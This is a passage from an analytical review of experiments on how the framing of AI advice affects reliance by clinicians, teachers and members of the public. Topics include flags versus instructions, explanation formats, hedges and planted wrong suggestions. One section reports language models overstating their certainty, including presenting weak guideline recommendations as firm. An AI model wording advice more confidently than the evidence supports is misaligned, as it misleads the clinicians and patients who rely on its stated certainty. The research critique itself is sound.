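Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their original, unbiased decisions, but the intervals don't quite support this. For clinicians, the race ratio under biased flags could plausibly be as high as 1.65, above the 1.54 found under biased instructions.

The researchers analysed each group separately, so their main results don't include a direct test of instructions against flags. In a rough comparison based on the published intervals, the gap between biased instructions and biased flags for religion is larger than chance would readily explain, among both clinicians (*p* ≈ 0.03) and non-experts (*p* ≈ 0.003). For race, the gap could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.25 for clinicians and 0.07 for non-experts).

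A second analysis gives clearer evidence. It estimates how much a recommendation to call the police, in either form, raised the odds that a participant did so:

| Participants | Unbiased instruction | Biased instruction | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |
| Non-experts | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |

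For the biased model, the difference between instructions and flags is well beyond chance in both populations by the same rough method (*p* < 0.001). The wording therefore changed how far people followed the model, but it is less certain how much it reduced racial bias.

### Weighing a flag or ignoring it

Hammaad Adam, the paper's lead author, told MIT EECS that a description "leaves room for a participant's own interpretation", whereas an instruction leaves little room for doubt. An instruction combines an estimate of the risk with a judgment that the risk is high enough to justify sending the police. A descriptive flag gives only the estimate, so the reader has to make that judgment and may notice that the call summary doesn't support it.

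In this experiment the remaining step was very short, because participants already had the rule that violence meant police. It is surprising that such a small change in wording had such a large effect, and a simpler explanation is that people ignored the flags. Three of the four ratios for flags are close to 1, as they would be if nobody had read them. Ignoring the flags would protect people from a biased model, but it would also prevent a good model from helping them.

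The exception is the ratio of 1.57 for clinicians with unbiased flags. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians used these flags but dismissed the biased ones, perhaps because the biased model recommended the police unreasonably often. If so, the flags worked as intended. But the interval for 1.57 barely excludes 1, and the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is only borderline significant (*p* ≈ 0.05), so this is weak evidence that clinicians could tell good flags from bad.

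The display may also have contributed, because participants in the instruction groups saw a message with every call, while those in the flag groups saw one only when the model detected a risk. A fairer comparison would add "our model has not flagged this call" to the unflagged calls. The researchers could also have asked participants to estimate the chance of violence before deciding. If participants had weighed the flags, their estimates should have risen even when their decisions stayed the same.

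Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested the mechanism on a different task. They asked 290 members of the British public whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no AI help, some saw a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation. Two other groups saw a recommendation and extra material.

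Benk and Miller measured the threshold of evidence at which people said yes. Signal detection theory separates this threshold, *c*, from *d′*, the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart:

*d′* = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose two responders each assess 100 violent men and 100 harmless ones. The first sends the police to 77 of the violent men and 11 of the harmless ones, and the second sends them to 89 and 23. Both make 166 correct decisions out of 200 and have the same *d′*, about 2. But *c* is 0.24 for the first responder and −0.24 for the second, who sends the police to about twice as many harmless men.

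In the word task, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Compared with no AI, recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 to 0.34, while evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which could be chance. This is consistent with people demanding less evidence of their own when they are given a conclusion. But each estimate has a standard error of about 0.06, so the gap between 0.19 and 0.09 doesn't firmly establish that a plain recommendation has a different effect from evidence alone. People took 48.5 seconds per decision when they explored the evidence and 28.9 when they got a plain recommendation.

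### Recommendations outside the crisis line

No direct replication of the crisis-line experiment appears to exist. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment*, tested something similar to one part of it. They showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman, and let them revise their answers after reading advice from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman, so the advice did not widen the gap between the two. This agrees with Adam and colleagues' result for unbiased instructions, but Goh and colleagues tested neither biased advice nor flags.

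Field evidence comes from Kentucky, where judges setting bail already had predictions of whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss court. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail if the predicted risk was low or moderate. The method of calculating risk did not change. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that decisions not to require money bail in these cases rose by about 50% from their earlier level.

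The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which Albright estimates they had previously used in about 80% of cases. After accounting for this requirement, she attributes a rise of 30% to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off to the recommendation itself. This is the strongest evidence that an instruction has an effect beyond that of a description, because the judges were professionals deciding real cases.

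Albright's explanation, unlike Adam's, is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if the defendant is later rearrested. Avoiding blame can hardly explain the behaviour of people answering an online survey, but it could give staff in a hospital or an emergency call centre another reason to follow an instruction.

### What flags cost

Describing a risk instead of recommending an action may be a simple safeguard against a biased or mistaken model. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, an experiment with 27 pilots, partly supports this. The pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions with a status display, a command display or no aid. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots using either display did worse than those with no aid, and those with command displays did worst. With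 nine pilots in each group the estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a wrong description can also do harm.

Replacing instructions with descriptions as a safeguard may also weaken good advice. *A national clinical decision support infrastructure* describes an analysis of 70 randomised trials of decision support in medicine, in which systems that gave recommendations improved care more often than those that gave only assessments (*p* = 0.0187). The analysis compared different systems in different trials, so the ones that gave recommendations may have been better in other ways. Still, a hospital that replaced every instruction with a flag might lose some of the software's benefit.

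*Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, argues that descriptive systems can also favour some goals and values over others. A flag for risk of violence draws attention to one feature of the call. For the delirious man, a "possible medical cause" flag might be equally accurate, but it would suggest sending an ambulance.

The two summaries of the stroke trial contain no instructions, yet they favour opposite decisions. The crisis-line participants could compare a one-line flag with the call summary in front of them, but a doctor who reads only a slanted summary has nothing to compare it with and can't ignore it without losing the facts too. Removing the recommendation from a summary would therefore do little to reduce slant in the rest of the text.

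### The same mark from a colleague or an AI

Readers often know whether advice came from a person or a machine, and this knowledge can also act as a frame. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this on 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of the five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. Others saw one with only one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposal to a colleague or to an AI grading system.

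The teachers then gave their own marks. The table shows how far these were from the fair mark, on average, and the difference after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county:

| Proposed mark | Colleague | AI | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

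Teachers left more of a harsh marking error uncorrected when they thought an AI had made it. Goulas and colleagues put the increase at 22%, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 as a share of 1.38. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or 14%. The label made no detectable difference for lenient marks, but the interval for that estimate is wide enough to include the effect found for harsh ones. Goulas and colleagues do report that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks when they analysed both together.

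Sher and McKenzie argue that a frame can be evidence. That might justify some label effects, since a teacher could have reason to trust an AI grader more or less than a colleague, but not this one, because the teachers could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers. The proposed mark was also plainly wrong, while a slanted but accurate summary contains no such error. Without a list of correct answers, the label might matter more, or the uncertainty might prompt teachers to think harder for themselves.

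It is unclear why the teachers deferred. Goulas and colleagues attribute 73% of the effect to the AI's perceived ability and 47% to its perceived responsibility, but these shares add up to more than 100%, so the two can't be separate causes. The teachers gave these ratings after marking the work. On average, they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the mark was harsh, so a higher overall opinion of the AI does not explain why they deferred to it.

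An AI label can also reduce a result's influence. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to estimate the chance of a urinary tract infection before and after seeing a test result. The study compared a familiar urine dipstick with a hypothetical AI tool, both with a stated sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 60%. With either test, a positive result should therefore raise a 50% estimate to 67%, and a negative one should lower it to 25%.

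Physicians moved their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third of them effectively ignored it. They mainly under-responded to negative results, and they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. The alternative to the AI label was a trusted instrument for physicians and a colleague for teachers, which may be why the label had opposite effects on the two groups. Evaluations of AI advice therefore need to show participants the label they would see in practice.

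## Explanations and expressed confidence in advice to radiologists

A language model that suggests a diagnosis usually gives reasons, and it can word the suggestion firmly or cautiously. Both the reasons and the wording could influence a doctor even if the diagnosis stays the same. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested different kinds of explanation on 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience.

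Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The cases came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists typed their answers instead of choosing from a list. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats, with any mistakes left in. The standard output gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The differential diagnosis output listed five possible diagnoses, most likely first, with a short justification for each. The chain-of-thought output gave step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

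| Format | Radiologists | Average length | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 24 | 63 words | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 209 words | 65% for the first item, 80% for all five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 189 words | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

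Only the chain-of-thought group clearly outperformed the control group. It also scored 7.2 points higher than the standard group and 9.7 points higher than the differential group. Length alone can't explain these differences, because the differential diagnosis lists were the longest output and helped least. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, and even the best group scored below 80%.

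However, the format also changed how often GPT-4 was right. A radiologist who always copied its first diagnosis would have scored 80% with the chain of thought, 75% with the standard output and 65% with the list. Those gaps could account for much of the difference between the groups, so the main result mixes the effect of better explanations with the effect of better advice.

### When GPT-4 was right and when it was wrong

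Spitzer and colleagues also report how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's, counting only the first item on each list. They separated the cases by whether the diagnosis was right and whether the explanation was:

| GPT-4's output | Standard | Differential | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
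| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the model's errors. The table supports this only when the chain of thought is compared with the list. Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with a chain of thought (30.4%) as with almost no explanation (25.0% and 30.6%). If they had been checking the reasoning, they should have agreed less when it was faulty, but they agreed slightly more. These are agreement rates, which include cases where the advice changed nothing, so the radiologists may have reached the right diagnosis from the images alone.

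The comparison of wrong diagnoses is also uneven, because GPT-4 was wrong in four cases with the chain of thought, five with the standard output and seven with the list, counting only the list's first item. The additional errors on the lists may have been more plausible and therefore harder for any radiologist to reject.

To separate format from accuracy, the researchers looked at cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. The published percentages fit a set of eight cases. Accuracy was 77.6% in the control group, 89.6% with the standard output, 94.0% with the chain of thought and 95.8% with the list, so the chain of thought had no advantage over the list. Spitzer and colleagues object that this comparison excludes the cases where AI support mattered most. The scores are also so high that GPT-4 must have been right in nearly all of these cases, so these cases are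 a poor test of how radiologists handle bad advice. In a regression on all the cases, adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis with the chain of thought were still about 1.7 times those with the standard output and 2.8 times those with the list.

The evidence that format matters by itself is therefore mixed. A cleaner experiment would fix the diagnosis for each patient and have the model present it in all three formats.

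### How a list or a chain of reasoning could change a diagnosis

Suppose a patient with a fever and a history of bowel cancer has a new spot on the liver with a bright rim. A chain of thought might mention the cancer, the new spot and its bright rim, and conclude that the cancer has spread. Each step is true, and a radiologist can check it against the image, but the chain leaves out the fever, which would suggest an abscess. A list with "metastasis" first and "abscess" second would show the radiologist both diagnoses.

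Doctors use differential diagnoses to avoid settling on one answer too early, but a list of five can look complete when it isn't. Spitzer and colleagues cite older research on fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure, in which people underestimated the causes that a diagram left out. The right diagnosis was missing from GPT-4's list in four of the 20 cases and second in another three, where the order favoured a wrong answer.

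A chain of thought has a different weakness. It reads like a record of how the model reached its diagnosis, but Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reflect how it decided. If it doesn't, the radiologist is checking an argument for the diagnosis, which may omit evidence against it.

Other experiments suggest that explanations can help people check advice or just make them more confident. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching to the AI's answer by 12%. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw an AI's answer and then its explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

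Citations give professionals something more definite to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no source supported the model, and in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did.

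The researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so the direction of causation is uncertain. A physician who finds the model's answer convincing may read its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. Still, a genuine source can support a wrong answer if it describes a similar disease or a different kind of patient, and checking the quotation's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

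### Longer explanations and phrases such as "I'm not sure"

Most experiments on confidence wording have used members of the public. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), 301 people without specialist knowledge estimated the probability that a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions were right. In the part of the study that varied the wording, the model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and gave a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none.

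People's confidence in an answer fell with each step down in expressed certainty and rose with each step up in explanation length. Longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), here the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and a Bayesian analysis found moderate evidence of no difference. The longer texts contained more reasons as well as more words, so the experiment doesn't show that padding alone would raise confidence.

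Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges on 404 members of the public, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. One group had no AI. The other groups saw the same information from an AI search assistant, which got four of the eight questions wrong. In two of these groups, half of the assistant's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

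| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| AI, general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy, while the effects of general hedges could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that the first person works better, because the difference between the two kinds of hedge was not significant either. People who saw general hedges agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, a bigger drop than in the first-person group (79.5% to 73.4%). The hedges also replaced the opening "Yes" or "No", so some of the effect may come from the answer being less direct.

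The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They helped partly because the assistant was so often wrong. With general hedges, users' accuracy rose from 32.8% to 48.0% on questions the AI got wrong, but fell from 94.8% to 83.1% on those it got right. If those effects held for an assistant that was right 90% of the time, hedging every answer would lower users' accuracy by about 9 points (0.1 × 15.2 − 0.9 × 11.7).

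A small change in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on those beginning "I'm sure it's" 88% of the time. An AI's certainty can also make people more confident in their own judgment. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high.

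This is a problem because models sometimes sound confident without good reason. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research in which models hedged little and reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* reports a more recent test, in which models answered questions about patients with an unruptured aneurysm, a weak spot in a brain artery. GPT-5.4 used 1.35 hedging words per 100 when the patient was anxious about treatment and 1.03 when the anxiety was about a rupture. A patient's anxiety is not evidence about the aneurysm, so it shouldn't affect how certain the advice sounds.

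### Calibration and the cost of sounding too sure

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If an adviser is well calibrated, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Steyvers and colleagues measured departures from this with the expected calibration error. They sorted answers into bands by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

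calibration error = sum over bands of (answers in band / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a model's diagnoses are right 70% of the time, but readers take its wording to mean 90%. All the answers fall in one band, so the error in readers' confidence is |0.9 − 0.7|, or 0.2. Now suppose a radiologist who is right 80% of the time on her own follows a simple rule: use the model's diagnosis if it seems more likely to be right than hers, and otherwise use her own. Over 100 cases:

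| How she reads the wording | What she does | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every case | Accepts all 100 diagnoses | 30 |
| 70% for every case | Makes all 100 diagnoses herself | 20 |
| 90% for 50 cases, 50% for the other 50, both correctly | Accepts 50 and makes 50 herself | 5 + 10 = 15 |

The overconfident wording causes 10 extra errors, but the number depends on her own accuracy. It would cause none for a radiologist who was right 65% of the time, who would do better to accept every diagnosis anyway, or for one who was right 95% of the time, who would ignore the model under either wording. Between 70% and 90%, the number of extra errors is 100 × (her accuracy − 0.7), so the wording does the most harm to a radiologist who is right just under 90% of the time.

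The last row, which assumes that she is equally accurate on both halves, shows why a correct average isn't enough. A model that was right 70% of the time and expressed 70% confidence in everything would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help her decide which diagnoses to doubt. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the models' internal probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect answers with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations did so with AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60.

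Matching the wording to those internal probabilities narrowed both the calibration gap and the gap in telling right answers from wrong. It did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions, probably because they had little relevant knowledge. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Radiologists have more relevant knowledge and might benefit more, but this experiment did not include any.

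### Whether confident wording can be an error

One view is that overconfident wording is a false report of certainty. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) draws on work in linguistics that treats a hedge as a signal of how committed the speaker is to a statement. On this view, "This is definitely a metastasis" makes a claim about both the patient and the strength of the evidence. The claim about the evidence can be false even if the patient does have a metastasis.

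Some radiologists have agreed on what probability certain phrases express, which makes claims that use them easier to check. *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication* defines "consistent with" as a probability above 90% and "suggestive of" as about 75%. If a model using this vocabulary wrote "consistent with metastasis" in 100 patients' reports and 75 of those patients had a metastasis, its wording would overstate the probability, though no single report could show this.

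The other view is that firm wording is a matter of style. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* advises radiologists to minimize hedging because it makes reports less useful. Readers also interpret expressions of certainty differently, which is why *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) represents each one as a spread of probabilities instead of a single number. If "likely" means 60% to one doctor and 85% to another, it is hard to call the word false when the actual probability is 70%.

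A preference for plain language doesn't justify overstating the evidence, but too much hedging can also misstate it. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* found that 15.5% of the original reports on suspected appendicitis were indeterminate. Reassessing the wording against fixed levels of certainty, without looking at the scans again, reduced this to 12.0%. Some reports had apparently sounded less certain than the radiologists were.

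The view that confident wording is only a matter of style is weakest where somebody has already graded the evidence. Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, asked GPT-5.2 about invented patients covered by 59 recommendations in European guidelines on colorectal care. Its answers matched the recommendation's content in 54 cases, but three specialists judged the firmness of the wording appropriate in only 44. They judged it appropriate for only five of the 15 weak recommendations. A typical fault was writing "should" or "must" where the guideline panel had deliberately left room for judgment.

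The specialists knew how strong each recommendation was, and the model answered each question only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the guidelines state the strength of every recommendation, so presenting a weak one as firm is an error. A fact checker who compared only the recommended treatment would miss that error. When the researchers told the model to match its wording to the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, 56 of the 59 answers were appropriately firm.

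A change of tense can have a similar effect in a summary of the stroke trial. "The drug cut strokes by 40%" is true of the patients in the trial, but changing "cut" to "cuts" makes it a claim about future patients. With 30 strokes against 50, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 6% to 62%, so a statistician could show that the present-tense version is too confident. "This drug is clearly the right choice for her" is harder to test, because the prescription is a judgment call.

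## What trials with deliberately wrong advice show about reliance

Researchers can measure how far professionals defer to AI by planting wrong advice among correct advice and counting how often people follow it. Following a planted error is better evidence of deference than ordinary agreement is, because a doctor working alone is less likely to arrive at that error than at the right answer. The method requires a known correct answer, so it works for mammograms and diagnostic puzzles but not for judgment calls.

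Some doctors would make the planted error even without the wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study of residents reading breast images, scores a response as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. Suppose 45 of 100 residents give the planted answer, and 15 of 100 would have given it without advice. The score is 45%, but the advice accounts for only 30 percentage points of it. A trial needs an unaided group or an unaided round to measure how many errors the advice caused, and some of the best-known trials have neither.

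### Twelve wrong suggestions among fifty mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The system was simulated, and the researchers chose the suggestions. Each suggestion was a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale that describes findings in breast images and helps determine the patient's next steps. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

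| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from the Radiological Society of North America's 2023 press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, which adds that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice. Experience made almost no difference when the system's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did about twice as well as the beginners but still misclassified more than half of the mammograms. Beginners were also swayed most when the system suggested too high a category, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the very experienced group.

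The 60-point drop among beginners compares wrong advice with right advice, not with unaided reading, so it does not measure the harm done by wrong advice. If a beginner working alone would classify 60% of mammograms correctly, right suggestions add 20 points and wrong ones take away 40.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' assessments of 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. On those scans, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating of "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The inexperienced readers were wrong in 11 of 30 readings even without AI, and in a trial with no such baseline, those errors would also have looked like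 effects of the AI. The very experienced readers' unchanged score is encouraging, but the study had only nine readers in total.

Sánchez points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the mammogram readings. The high error rate could have inflated the result or reduced it. Frequent errors give readers more chances to become suspicious, so readers might be more likely to accept wrong advice from a system that erred only once in 200 cases.

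In an experiment that Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice impaired physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

Another study in Sánchez's review tested omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. They caught a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked unaided, and 39% when they had the AI prompts. The study is small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors. Still, it comes closer than the other results in this group to the problem of a summary that leaves something out. A missing prompt is not a false statement about the image, but readers given prompts elsewhere were less likely to find the cancer.

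### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, deliberately put errors in written advice. Their 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

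Half of the physicians received the model's unmodified, error-free recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors for three of the six patients. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence cited for and against them, and the next steps proposed. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

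Those averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include three patients for whom both groups had good advice. If the planted errors did not affect the results for those three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points becomes about 23 points for the other three. If the errors also did not affect the 30% of physicians who never consulted the model, the gap for those other three patients is about 33 points among physicians who did.

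Like Dratsch and colleagues, Qazi and colleagues had no group without AI, so the gap again combines help from good advice with harm from bad advice. The result shows that bad advice could still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course, but as Sánchez notes, it can't show whether the course helped, because there was no untrained group.

### Pathologists with ten seconds on the clock

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used an AI's real mistakes instead of planted ones. Its 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images again with the AI's predictions on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, participants assessed half of the images against a 10-second countdown.

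The percentage matters because some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. The researchers therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, participants moved across this threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a wrong answer in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The researchers divided 38 by 560 to get an automation-bias rate of about 7%, which is within the 6% to 11% that an older review found in other medical specialities.

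Rates of automation bias depend on what the researchers divided by, so this 7% is not directly comparable with the 80% of mammograms that beginners got wrong after a wrong suggestion. The pathologists' figure is a share of all decisions, including those where the AI was right. On the same basis, the beginners' errors after wrong suggestions come to 0.80 × 12 out of 40 mammograms, or 24%. The pathologists' figure also excludes answers that were wrong from the start.

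Although harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones, the AI improved the estimates overall. Without time pressure, the average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points, and with time pressure it fell from 15.3 to 12.2.

Participants made 19 harmful switches both with and without time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points off, compared with 19.4). Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with only 19 cases in each condition and widely scattered errors, chance could easily produce that gap (*p* ≈ 0.2 on a rough test).

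There is better evidence that time pressure increases reliance on the advice. The average weight of advice, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it, was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it (*p* = 0.017). More experienced participants gave the AI less weight, and those who felt more confident while using the AI gave it more.

The absolute level of about 0.5 is less trustworthy than the difference. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the measure that ignores direction:

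weight = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

A pathologist might first estimate 30%, ignore an AI prediction of 50%, and estimate 20% when she sees the image again two weeks later. Her score would be 10/(30 + 10), or 0.25, even though she moved away from the advice. Tumour estimates vary a good deal, so some of the apparent deference, and some of the 38 harmful switches, may come from pathologists' own inconsistency between rounds. A third group that did both rounds without AI would have shown how much estimates change without advice.

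The researchers also fitted a regression, which gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.44 and the participant's own first estimate 0.55. The regression takes direction into account, but it could still overstate the AI's influence. A good AI and a pathologist taking a careful second look would both come close to the real percentage, so they would agree to some extent even if the pathologist never saw the AI's number. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because a further analysis found that estimates also moved toward the AI's predictions when those were inaccurate, though less strongly.

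### Labels that patients' recoveries contradicted

Radiologists in the mammogram experiment could not find out when a suggestion was wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians a running record of outcomes that contradicted the AI. They used an online survey platform to recruit 223 people who said they worked as doctors, 105 for one experiment and 118 for another.

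Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

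| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the rating for the low-sensitivity group was almost exactly right, and the error was all in the "highly sensitive" group. The physicians' own choices may explain this. They followed the label and treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients, which left only about three of 30 untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered anyway. They therefore missed some of the evidence against the label. In the low-sensitivity group they left about 13 untreated, enough for a reasonable comparison.

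Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggled to learn from the evidence, but the first experiment gave them little evidence to learn from. An average participant treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With samples that small, equal recovery rates are compatible with a true difference of up to about 28 percentage points. Nothing in the instructions indicated that the AI was untested, and a physician who assumed it had been validated could reasonably keep believing in a difference of 18 or 19 percentage points.

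That defence fails for the second experiment. Across both labels, the average participant treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated. Equal recovery in the two sets rules out a benefit much above 23 points, so ratings of 47 and 68 were far too high. But the AI may have contributed little to the larger mistake of believing in a useless drug. People often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway, and neither experiment had a group that saw the patients without labels. The AI label does explain the 20-point gap between the two ratings.

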